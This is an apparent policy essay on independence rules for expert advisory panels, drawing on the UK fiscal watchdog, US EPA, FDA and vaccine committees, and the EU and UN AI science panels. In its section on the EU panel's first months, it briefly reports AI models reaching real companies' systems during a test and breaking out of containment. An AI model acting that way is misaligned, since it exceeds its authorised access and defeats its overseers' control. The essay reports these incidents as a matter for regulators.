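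The OBR then accidentally made its forecast available online about 40 minutes early on Budget day, 26 November (Scottish Financial Review, *OBR chair Hughes resigns after budget leak scandal*, 2025). The OBR attributes this to a misconfigured website that left the document without proper protection. Its non-executive members led a rapid investigation. *HMT launches search for next OBR chair* (Markson, 2026) reports that outsiders were believed to have had early access to sensitive information on previous occasions, and that a minister spoke of "systemic issues" at the office.

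Hughes resigned on 1 December. The Treasury Committee had approved his second five-year term less than five months earlier, according to the OBR's *Richard Hughes reappointment confirmed by Commons Treasury Committee*.

Protected tenure had no formal role in Hughes's departure, because the Chancellor didn't try to dismiss him. A faulty website probably wouldn't have counted as misconduct. However, the Treasury's framework document makes the chair, as the office's accounting officer, personally responsible for day-to-day operations, and Hughes said he took full personal responsibility for the error.

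There is no sign that the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, used the error to get rid of Hughes, whom she had nominated for a second term that year. But a less scrupulous government could use an operational failure to press a troublesome chair to resign, without needing MPs' consent. One safeguard would be to delay a resignation until the Treasury Committee had questioned the chair in public. Hughes appeared before the committee only after he had been gone for almost three months.

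Curtice and colleagues suggest that a chief executive or chief operating officer run the office, so that the committee can concentrate on forecasts. The OBR would then be less likely to lose its leading forecaster over an operational failure. An AI panel that holds secrets about unreleased models should probably divide the work the same way, because a leak could otherwise end the career of the member whose technical judgement the panel most needs.

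The security fix also reduced the OBR's separation from the Treasury, which now publishes the office's market-sensitive reports on the government's website. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, stressed that the Treasury does this without interfering. The risk of interference seems small, because delaying an awkward forecast on Budget day would cause an immediate scandal.

### More than seven months without a chair

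After Hughes resigned, HM Treasury promised to start recruiting "in the coming weeks". It opened the search on 20 February 2026, 81 days after he left. In the meantime the other two committee members, David Miles and Tom Josephs, led the office and produced the March forecast.

John Grady, an MP on the Treasury Committee, argued that an OBR without a chair was not properly constituted. Treasury officials pointed out that the Act provides for vacancies, stating that a vacancy does not affect the validity of anything the office does. The OBR's three forecasters share responsibility and two could carry on without the third, whereas Canada's law gave one officer the authority to release reports.

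The arrangement still had weaknesses. Miles and Josephs, who were running the office, were both in their first terms, so they could hope for reappointment by the Chancellor whose finances they were judging. One non-executive member, Susan Rice, was due to leave on 19 June, and a few days later the OBR was advertising for two new non-executives.

In June, Reeves nominated Jonathan Haskel, an economist and former member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, as chair. According to Beyond the Vote's *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel as Chair* (2026), MPs had three weeks to consider him, although their own guidance calls for four and a half months. They consented on 16 July but, in a passage Beyond the Vote quotes, objected to the Treasury's "leisurely approach" and warned that a future committee could ignore its requests to move quickly.

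The delay weakened the MPs' veto. If they had rejected Haskel, the OBR might have had no chair for the autumn Budget. When Grady asked Bell in June about a contingency plan, Bell did not offer one. A legal deadline for nominations would give MPs time to reject a nominee. The law could also let the committee choose an interim chair if the Chancellor missed the deadline.

Reeves had left office by the time Haskel faced his first Budget. Alencar (2026) reports in *Healey faces ‘£11bn hole’ as growth slashed and inflation to rise* that Haskel spoke after the new Chancellor, John Healey, delivered the Budget on 28 October, and that the OBR forecast weaker growth and higher inflation.

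## US science advisory committees: barring experts with ties and dismissing whole panels

Fiscal councils mainly need protection from the government, but scientists who advise US federal agencies often have ties both to the agency, which may fund their research, and to the companies it regulates, which may pay them as consultants. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred scientists who held its grants from its advisory committees, and in 2025 the health secretary dismissed every member of a committee on vaccines. Officials defended both decisions as ways to make the advice more independent.

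### The EPA's ban on its own grant holders

On 31 October 2017, Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, announced a ban on EPA grant recipients serving on any of the agency's 22 advisory committees. According to Agri-Pulse's *New policy on EPA science panels excludes EPA grant recipients* (2017), no member could hold a current EPA grant as principal investigator or co-investigator, or otherwise stand to gain substantially from one. State, tribal and local government agencies with EPA grants were exempt.

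Under the earlier rules, grant holders could serve if they recused themselves from matters that would specially affect their own grants, according to Midpage's *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020). Under the ban, a scientist with an EPA grant to study drinking water could no longer advise the agency even on air pollution.

The EPA said in *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017) that it aimed to free advisers from any real, apparent or potential interference with their objectivity. The agency calculated that members of three major panels had received about $77 million in EPA grants over three years while serving, according to The Daily Signal's *EPA Chief Scott Pruitt Bars Government-Funded Science Advisers From Panels*. A researcher whose laboratory depends on an agency's money may well hesitate to tell the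 agency that its science is poor. Reason's *D.C. Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees* notes that Pruitt and others also thought the committees leaned towards regulation.

Opponents replied that the ban excluded the people who knew most. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) describes court briefs arguing that EPA grants are so competitive that the winners are likely to be leaders in their fields. The agency also directs its grants towards new environmental problems, on which few other people are experts. An EPA grant is therefore a sign of knowledge as well as a tie to the agency. Similarly, reviewers of medical research grants judged quality best in the areas they favoured.

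The ban forced grant holders on the committees to give up either the grant or the seat. Three scientists who had held EPA grants and served on committees were among those who sued. But Pruitt had already shown that he could change a panel without a conflict rule. In May 2017, he told nine of the 18 members of one scientific board that he would not renew their terms (EHS Daily Advisor, 2017).

### Independence from the funder or from industry

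A rule against ties to the funder changes the mix of people who remain eligible. Suppose that 50 of 100 qualified candidates hold grants from the agency, 20 have ties to the industry it regulates and 30 have neither. If a ten-member panel reflects this pool, two members have industry ties. If the agency bars its grant holders, only 50 candidates are left, and a panel that reflects the new pool has four members with industry ties. In general,

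new industry share = old industry share / (1 − share of candidates barred)

if nobody has both kinds of tie. The panel has become freer from its funder but closer to industry, even though the rule doesn't mention industry.

The ban's effect depends on who fills the vacant seats. Pruitt's directive also asked for more members from state, tribal and local governments and from states that had supplied few members. An agency head who followed that advice could have replaced grant holders with state officials. But the exemption for state agencies is hard to reconcile with the reason for the ban, because a state official whose department depends on EPA money also has a reason not to offend the EPA.

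The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees to be "fairly balanced", and Pruitt cited this requirement to support his directive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Scott Pruitt Deals Yet Another Blow to Independent Science Advice* objected that, for the EPA's Science Advisory Board, the agency's own plan defined balance as a range of scientific and technical expertise. On that definition, a panel needs members who together understand the problem, not an industry scientist to offset each scientist with a government grant.

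### How the courts ruled in 2020

Federal trial courts in Washington, D.C. and Massachusetts first ruled for the EPA, holding that they could not review the directive. Appeals courts overturned both decisions in 2020. The D.C. appeals court found that it could review the directive because federal regulations on committee membership used mandatory language, which gave it a standard to apply (Justia's *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, 2020). Judge David Tatel wrote for a unanimous panel that the EPA had "failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", namely how the directive affected its legal duties to use good science (E&E News' *D.C. Circuit hands down ‘resounding win for science’*).

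A court in New York had also ruled against the EPA, and on 15 April 2020 it struck down the ban, refusing to leave it in force while the agency looked for a better justification. These rulings did not decide whether an agency may ever bar its grant holders from its advisory committees. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the EPA could still have tried again by changing the policy or fixing the defects in its procedure.

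The ban had by then lasted almost two and a half years. On a panel with staggered three-year terms, about 80 percent of the seats would come up for renewal in that time. The New York court did not make the EPA reopen any committee's membership (National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*), so people the agency had appointed under an unlawful rule could keep their seats. A law could deal with this by letting wrongly excluded candidates reapply at once, or by cutting short the terms of anyone appointed under the rule.

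### How drug advisers with company ties vote

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve certain drugs. Many of these experts have worked for drug companies. Members vote in public and disclose their interests, so researchers can compare their votes with those interests.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 FDA drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest at 73 percent of the meetings, but only 1 percent of committee members were recused. About a fifth of consulting arrangements were worth more than $10,000, according to HealthDay's *FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest Assessed*.

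Members with any kind of conflict were about 1.1 times as likely as those without one to favour the drug under review. Lurie and colleagues wrote that "such a level of bias would never be tolerated in a jury", according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2006). But removing the votes of everyone with a conflict would not have changed the majority's verdict at any meeting they studied. They warned that their samples for the voting analysis were small and that some members may not have disclosed every tie.

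A larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions, from 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It compared three groups of members: those with financial interests only in the sponsor (the company seeking approval), those with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors, and those with no ties.

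The results are odds ratios, which divide the odds of a favourable vote among members with a given tie by the odds among members with no ties. The odds are the chance of a favourable vote divided by the chance of an unfavourable one. The last column below converts the ratios into percentages, assuming, for illustration, that members without ties support the sponsor half the time.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
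|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50 percent |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54 percent |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60 percent |
| Seat on an advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83 percent |

The small difference for members with ties to several companies could easily be due to chance. Someone who works for several competitors has less to gain from the success of any one product, and companies probably can't expect much loyalty from a consultant who advises their rivals.

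These figures do not prove that payments changed anybody's mind. A company may invite experts onto its advisory board because they already think well of its drug. The reason for the bias makes little difference when choosing a panel's members, since such an expert is likely to favour the sponsor either way. A favourable vote may also be correct, and neither comparison of votes shows which members judged the drugs more accurately.

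One member's ties to a sponsor usually have little effect on a committee's verdict because the committees are large. Pham-Kanter's data contain about 13 votes per question. A member who supports the sponsor 60 percent of the time instead of 50 adds an average of a tenth of a vote to the sponsor's side, and a member of the sponsor's advisory board adds only a third of a vote. The same bias would affect the verdict much more on a five-member AI panel. Vote counts also don't measure how a persuasive member changes other members' opinions during the discussion.

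### What recusal, waivers and bans cost

A waiver officially permits someone with a conflict to take part, usually because the committee needs their knowledge. It preserves more expertise than the other two remedies and leaves no seat empty, but readers may trust the advice less. An official who appoints the panel could also shape its opinions by waiving the rules for some candidates and enforcing them against others. Someone other than the appointing authority should therefore grant the waivers, and the reasons should be published.

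Recusal removes fewer members from each review than a ban does when members' ties are spread across many companies. For example, a nine-member panel might review one developer's AI model at a time and have six members with ties, two to each of three developers. Each review would lose two members, and seven would still vote. If all six had ties to the same developer, only three could vote on its models, possibly too few for a quorum. In either case, a ban would remove all six from every review, and the appointing authority would have to replace them.

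The Searle Civil Justice Institute, part of a research centre on law and economics, reports concern inside and outside the FDA that strict limits on committee members with conflicts of interest could worsen the agency's decisions. The FDA Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 relaxed those limits. Researchers have much better evidence on how members voted than on how many seats the stricter rules left empty or how good the replacements were. This gap matters when deciding whether to ban members with conflicts, because a ban's main benefit, a slightly less biased vote, seems modest on a large committee, and its main drawback is largely unmeasured.

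Membership rules do not cover outside speakers, so a panel whose members have no conflicts of interest may still hear much of its evidence from people who have them. Hayes and Prasad (2018) describe two studies of members of the public who spoke at drug committee meetings. In the first, covering 2001 to 2004, 284 of 771 speakers disclosed a financial conflict, and about four in ten made no disclosure statement. In the second, covering cancer drug meetings from 2009 to 2014, 31 of 103 speakers reported ties to the company seeking approval.

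### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the US government on vaccines since 1964. It traditionally reviewed the evidence and voted, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then decided whether to adopt its recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026). Its advice has unusual legal force because private insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to patients once the CDC adopts the recommendation, and several public health programmes also depend on its lists. A government therefore gains more from controlling the membership of ACIP than that of an ordinary advisory panel.

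On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the vaccine committee. California Insider's *Judge Blocks Appointees to RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel* quotes his statement that the committee would no longer be "a rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas". His department said the change would restore public trust in vaccines.

The evidence from drug committees gives some reason to worry about experts with ties to a single manufacturer. It supports checking each member's ties and recusing or replacing the few who have serious ones. Dismissing all 17 members removed people regardless of their ties, and the committee lost what they had learned about the job.

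Two days after the mass dismissal, Kennedy appointed the first replacements and had a committee entirely of his own choosing. He added other members in September 2025 and in January and February 2026. By contrast, a secretary who waited for terms to expire on a 17-member panel with evenly staggered four-year terms would fill about four seats a year and need just over two years to choose a majority.

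*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), a federal judge's ruling on the changes, found that Kennedy had skipped the rigorous screening the government had used for decades. Kennedy also removed representatives of outside medical organisations from the working groups that study evidence and draft recommendations, calling the organisations "special interest groups".

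### What changed in the advice

The new committee soon changed vaccine policy:

- In June 2025 it recommended that flu vaccines no longer contain thimerosal, a preservative.
- In September it stopped recommending COVID vaccination as routine and left the decision to patients and their doctors. It also recommended against the combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine for children under four, as Lee (2025), in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*, reports.
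- In December it voted 8 to 3 to let parents decide individually about hepatitis B vaccination for babies whose mothers test negative, including the dose at birth.

The committee took the December vote without a meta-analysis or a scientific framework for evaluating the evidence, according to Avalere Health's *December 2025 ACIP Insights and 2026 Emerging Priorities*. The proposal suggested a first dose at two months, but nobody presented data to support that age. Three voting members of the hand-picked panel objected to the lack of a proper assessment, but they were too few to change the result.

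Kennedy's department bypassed the vaccine committee even after he had chosen its members. He had changed the COVID recommendations in May 2025 without consulting the old committee, and in January 2026 the department cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from seventeen to eleven without involving the new one. Rules on appointment and removal achieve little if the government can bypass the panel, so a founding law should also list the decisions that need the panel's advice first.

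### The vaccine litigation

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued in July 2025. Government lawyers argued that the courts had no authority over these decisions. When Judge Murphy asked whether a court could review a recommendation to get a shot that causes measles, the government's lawyer said it could not.

On 16 March 2026 Murphy ruled that the groups were likely to succeed in their challenge to the new committee and the January schedule. The law requires a fair balance of members and protection from inappropriate influence by both special interests and the appointing authority. Removing every member with an industry connection does not ensure protection from the appointing authority, because the panel can still depend on the secretary.

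Murphy suspended the January changes, the appointments of 13 members, and all the new committee's votes (Groom Law Group's *Court Stays the Updated Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*). The childhood schedule went back to the May 2025 version. But the order did not reverse the dismissals, so the old members did not return. Of the committee's 15 members, only the two Kennedy had appointed in February were unaffected.

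ACIP then stopped meeting. In June, Woodward and Zorn (2026) told the appeals court in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that one judge had frozen the national immunisation system. Stobbe (2026) reports in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that vaccine recommendations had stopped by late September.

The government appealed only against the block on the 13 appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer said the committee could not meet because the court might block new appointees too. The appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, complained that Murphy had not explained why blocking the appointees was legally justified (Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The committee had cancelled two meetings since March and seemed likely to cancel a third.

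The lawsuit took just over eight months to undo much of the new advice, and then left the country without a working committee. A better rule would return dismissed members to their seats until a court decided whether the dismissals and new appointments were lawful. A secretary would gain little by dismissing a whole panel if the law also required another body, such as a national academy, to nominate replacements for anyone dismissed early, and limited those replacements to the rest of the old term.

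Courts could intervene in both the EPA and vaccine cases because laws or regulations set standards for committees. An AI panel that exists only by a minister's decision or a company's policy may have no such standard to invoke. Even if it does, and a court restores the panel after eight months, a developer could by then have released several models that the panel should have assessed.

### AI experts with grants, shares or computing credits

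An AI panel's best candidates may hold shares in a developer they used to work for, run projects on a developer's research grant, or use a developer's models with free computing credits, and the panel needs different rules for these different ties.

Candidates should sell any shares in frontier AI developers before joining, since owning them adds nothing to a candidate's expertise. Some can't sell because the company is private and restricts sales. Recusing them from reviews of that company would not be enough, since they also gain if the panel is hard on its competitors. They could still brief the panel as outside witnesses if they disclose the shareholding.

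Research grants are more like the ties in the EPA case, because the work they pay for may be what qualifies the candidate. A candidate who is recused only from reviews of the developer that provides the grant could still contribute their knowledge to the rest of the panel's work. Limiting how many members may have ties to any one developer would help avoid mass recusals. On a panel of nine, a limit of two leaves at least seven members to vote on each developer's models.

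Pham-Kanter's finding that ties to several companies are less worrying applies best to reviews of a single product. If an AI panel advises on rules for the whole industry, such as compulsory testing before release, all the developers may want the same advice. A researcher with grants from four of them then has four funders with a common interest, and their competition no longer offers much protection.

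Computing credits may be worth little to a researcher personally but still be essential to their work. A developer could decline to renew them after a critical report without giving a reason. The panel can remove this pressure by paying for its members' computing from its own budget. This keeps the expert on the panel without leaving them dependent on the developer, which neither a ban nor recusal can do.

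A government might also copy the EPA and bar researchers who hold public grants, so that nobody on the panel depended on the state. This would be especially risky in AI, because many of the remaining experts work for developers or receive funding from them. Any rule against one kind of funding should therefore come with an estimate of who would still be eligible and who funds them.

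## The EU's scientific panel on general-purpose AI

A law set standards for the US vaccine committee's membership, which allowed groups to challenge the new committee in court. The European Union has also put its AI panel's rules into law. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, and a regulation of March 2025 covers how members join, leave and issue alerts. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

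The panel most needs independence from the companies that make general-purpose AI models, because those companies are under scrutiny. It also needs independence from the Commission, since it may have to tell the Commission that its enforcement of the law is too weak.

### What the panel does

*Article 68*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists mostly technical tasks for the panel. The panel helps the AI Office develop ways of testing what models can do, and warns it about systemic risks, which are dangers that could spread across the EU from the most capable models. It also supports the national authorities that police AI products, if they ask and the AI Office agrees.

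The panel also advises on which models to classify as posing systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A company whose model is classified as posing systemic risk must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

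### How an alert works

The panel's strongest formal power is the "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Article 90* gives the grounds for one, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) adds the procedure:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert, which they can do at any time without a request. They need reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk.
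2. They set out the facts and their reasons, and name a contact at the company. They can include information they have gathered themselves.
3. A simple majority of the panel's members, 31 of the current 60, votes to send it.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. It can ask for more information, and the two weeks start only when the alert is complete.
5. The AI Office decides whether to demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the company to take measures. Before acting it must inform the AI Board, where the member states sit. Otherwise it closes the alert.

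An alert therefore obliges the Commission to consider the matter and make a decision, but not to do anything about the model. The AI Office doesn't have to give reasons for closing an alert, although it must give them when it refuses to provide the panel with information. Alerts are also not among the documents that the panel's secretariat must publish, so thirty-one scientists on the panel could conclude that a model was dangerous without the public hearing of it. These requirements are weaker than the comply-or-explain rule for fiscal councils.

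Some secrecy makes sense, since a public alert might show criminals how to misuse a model. But the AI Office could publish its reasons some months after closing an alert, with sensitive details removed. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, asked for something similar in its comments on the draft regulation. Its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) proposed deadlines for answering the panel's requests for information and prompt publication of the decisions. The final regulation includes the deadlines but does not require prompt publication.

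### What the panel can see

The panel has no right of its own to access models. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to open a model to testing or hand over source code, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The Commission may appoint panel members to carry out the tests on its behalf.

The panel must request company documents through the AI Office. The request must come from a rapporteur, the member who leads on a task, and a third of the members must authorise it. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office then weighs the request against the company's trade secrets. ICCL wanted the references to trade secrets removed because members are already legally bound to secrecy, but the Commission kept them.

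If the request succeeds, only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task, normally two, may read the documents, and only for a limited time. If the documents were alarming and the panel voted on an alert, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed would have to come from members who hadn't read them. Those members would all depend on the same three colleagues, so the panel's size would do little to correct the three's mistakes.

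The Commission also chooses the rapporteurs, in consultation with the panel's chair, so members who start an alert on their own initiative may have nobody entitled to request documents. They can still test any model on sale, as many of them do in their ordinary jobs, but they learn little this way about unreleased models or accidents inside a company.

### The membership rules

The European Commission selects up to 60 members from applicants to a public call, after consulting the AI Board on the number. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked for a PhD or equivalent experience, a proven scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model evaluation, cyberattacks, and the measurement of computing power.

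The panel should have between one and three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that suitable people apply and the panel still covers the necessary expertise. At least four-fifths of members must come from these 30 countries, which leaves at most 12 seats for people from elsewhere. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission prefers the one from the underrepresented gender.

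Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one if this could affect their independence. They must publish a declaration of interests covering their jobs, consultancies and research support from the previous five years. It also covers current investments of more than €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the panel's field, and relevant interests of members' partners, children and parents.

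The draft regulation would have barred "financial or other interests in a provider", but the final text has no automatic ban on owning shares. This seems the wrong concession, because the panel would lose very little knowledge if shareholdings were banned.

The case for flexibility was stronger for contracts. Anyone who pays for ChatGPT has a contract with OpenAI, and the Act defines "provider" broadly enough to include a university that runs its own chatbot, so a literal ban on contracts with providers could have excluded much of the field. Instead, officials decide which ties matter. They can reject a candidate with a conflict of interest, or appoint the person but keep them out of certain discussions and votes.

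The rule does not cover contracts held by a member's employer, so a member could work for a firm that sells safety tests to developers, although the declaration covers outside support for a member's research institution. The regulation also sets no cooling-off period before or after a member's term. An engineer could apply the day after leaving a developer, which brings in fresh knowledge, but could also join a developer as soon as their term ended.

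Terms last two years and can be renewed, with no stated limit on renewals, but the Commission needs no ground to refuse one. It may dismiss members who lose their independence or break confidentiality, and the 2025 call adds a vaguer ground, that a member is "no longer capable of contributing effectively". Disagreeing with the Commission isn't a ground for dismissal, but the Commission judges whether a ground applies, and the regulation doesn't provide for a hearing. When the Commission dismisses a member, it fills the seat for the rest of the term, usually from a reserve list of qualified applicants.

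The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, provide the panel's secretariat. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Members can claim travel expenses, but they are paid only as rapporteurs or contributors on tasks the AI Office has requested. They are not paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative, which is the most independent thing they can do.

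### The 60 experts

Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most work in academia, and the rest work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector, according to the Commission. Ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers (ELLIS, 2026).

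The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The University of Cambridge names four other panel members who work or used to work at the centre.

Some members have worked at frontier developers or test their models. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Mantas Mazeika, of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in the United States, contributed to a benchmark for measuring and reducing malicious use of AI, according to CAIS.

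Critics attacked the selection rules from opposite sides before the Commission chose anyone. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, objected in Tech Policy Press to the national quotas that member states had insisted on. He doubted that small countries such as Malta and Cyprus would each have a suitable expert, and he wanted the panel to include independent testers of frontier models, some of them in their 20s and 30s. He accepted that many of the best candidates would have links to industry, and thought this would be fine if enough other members had none and the panel as a whole was impartial.

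ICCL argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that conflicts of interest could not be managed and had to be eliminated, because AI companies had spent so heavily on universities and think tanks. It expected no shortage of excellent academics without conflicts, because the EU and its member states fund many of the best. It also warned that companies could overturn decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, and cited a 2024 ruling on a medicine.

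The Commission has replied mostly through its appointments. It says it considered nationality and gender as well as ensuring "top-tier expertise", and it appointed several of the outside testers Zenner wanted. It could do so partly because the quotas depend on members' nationality, not where they work. Mazeika has one of Lithuania's two places, and an Italian and a Spaniard on the panel both work at the Cambridge centre.

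Still, the quotas had some effect. Every EU country has at least one member, and seven countries, among them France and Germany, have the maximum of three. Eleven members come from countries other than EU members, Iceland and Norway, one short of the limit. Without the quotas, the Commission might have appointed more people from Britain and the United States, where many of the organisations that test frontier models are based. But the quotas also give each member state some reason to trust the panel, which may matter when national authorities need its help.

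ICCL's stricter standard would probably have excluded some of the people who know most about frontier models. ICCL's concern matters more for the few members who handle a particular task, because a biased rapporteur could shape the whole opinion, while one biased vote in 60 hardly matters. The regulation sensibly requires a check for conflicts when the Commission assigns tasks, as well as at appointment.

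### The first six months

The panel had an urgent problem to consider soon after the AI Office began enforcing its rules in August 2026. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents. Legal experts were questioning the extent of the EU's powers.

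On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor how models reason, and AI that improves itself. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every case in which a model had broken out of containment, say whether this had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result.

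Members first met in person at the panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office told them about its first enforcement actions, and members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert.

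The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic show the benefit of working closely with an enforcer. The panel could not have compelled either company to answer, but the AI Office could draw on the panel members' expertise to question them. The panel's own programme progressed more slowly. Its members had served almost a quarter of their two-year term and were still deciding what to work on.

### A separate forum for stakeholders

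The Act gives companies and campaigners their own body, the Advisory Forum. According to the European Commission, it has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applications. *Article 67* of the Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between small companies and larger ones. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do three standards organisations.

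| | Scientific panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of membership | Personal expertise | Expertise and a balance of interests |
| Ties to AI providers | No job or contract that could affect independence | Allowed |
| Term | Two years, no stated limit on renewal | Two years, renewable once |
| Chair | Members recommend, Commission appoints | Members elect two co-chairs |
| Rules of procedure | Secretariat must agree | Forum draws up its own |
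| Starting its own work | Can prepare alerts and other tasks | Gives opinions on request |

The Forum thus runs its own affairs more freely than the panel, but it can't issue alerts. On 16 November it elected one co-chair from a digital rights group and one from a Portuguese AI company, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

Separating the two bodies makes advice easier to interpret. If a single committee contained both scientists and company representatives, a cautious statement might reflect weak evidence or a compromise with industry, and readers couldn't tell which. With two bodies, a developer can argue openly that a rule would cost too much, while the panel considers only whether a model is dangerous. The Forum could also include experts with serious conflicts of interest, as ICCL suggested if the Commission could not find enough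 experts without such conflicts.

The separation has limits, because experts also have causes they support. CAIS wrote that the panel's mandate "sits squarely" within its own mission of turning safety research into governance. The CAIS researcher on the panel serves in a personal capacity, and holding strong views on AI risk is not improper, but someone who considers those risks exaggerated might not see him as neutral.

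It also works only if both bodies exist when officials make decisions. In April 2026, civil society groups complained in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* that the Commission had not announced the Forum's members seven months after applications closed. Meanwhile, the AI Office and member states were deciding how to apply the law, and groups without contacts in Brussels found it hard to take part.

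### Dependence on the Commission

The Commission chooses the panel's members, appoints its chair, assigns and pays for most of its work, controls its access to information and decides which members to reappoint. No parliamentary committee has a veto over the members like the one British MPs have over the Office for Budget Responsibility's forecasters.

The special meeting in October shows how this could cause trouble. That day, Virkkunen called Europe's rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). A panel member who disagreed would have had to contradict a senior figure in the institution that will decide on renewals in 2028. There is no sign that anyone held back, and most members have careers elsewhere, so losing the seat would do them little harm. The Commission also has reason to want honest advice,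 because companies can challenge its decisions in court.

Control of the agenda may be a greater risk than members' fear of losing their seats. Busy academics tend to do the work they are asked and paid to do. If the AI Office never asks the panel whether the Office's own enforcement is adequate, the panel may not find time to raise the question. Paying members for alerts that a third of the panel has agreed to prepare would help, as would giving the chair a small research budget.

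The short terms are harder to defend. All 60 end together, so the panel could lose most of its experience at once. The same Commission, which has a five-year term, will also choose both this panel and the next. The last selection took nearly a year from call to appointment. If the next takes as long, the Commission will have to open it around June 2027, only halfway through the members' terms. Under the call, members stay until their term ends "or until replaced", which may prevent a gap like the one in Canada, but the regulation has no such clause.

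Single four-year terms, with 15 seats falling vacant each year, would keep more experience on the panel and end renewals. A Commission serving five years would still choose most of the panel. To prevent that, another body, such as a committee of the European Parliament, would have to share in the selection.

Longer terms would also make it harder to keep the panel's technical knowledge current, especially as nobody now working for a frontier developer can join. The reserve list currently only supplies replacements, but the panel could partly solve this problem by also using the list to bring in specialists for single tasks. The panel may hold hearings with outsiders, where developers' engineers can contribute. They will know more about the newest models than anyone on the panel, though they may say only what their employers permit.

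## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The EU's scientific panel depends on a single institution, the European Commission. Governments from all over the world vote on the members of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, but no government approves what the panel writes. The panel has this freedom partly because its founders intended it and partly because they couldn't agree on more detailed rules.

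### What the resolution requires

The General Assembly, in which all 193 UN member states have a seat, created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. Its rules come from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025):

- Size and term: 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, which means that they don't represent a government or employer.
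- Selection: the Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly then appoints. The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to governments' nominees but needn't choose them.
- Limits: no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve.
- Interests: candidates must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so after appointment.
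- Leadership: the members elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs. One co-chair must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one.
- Support: the Secretary-General provides a secretariat from existing UN resources. Governments, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions, which must be public.
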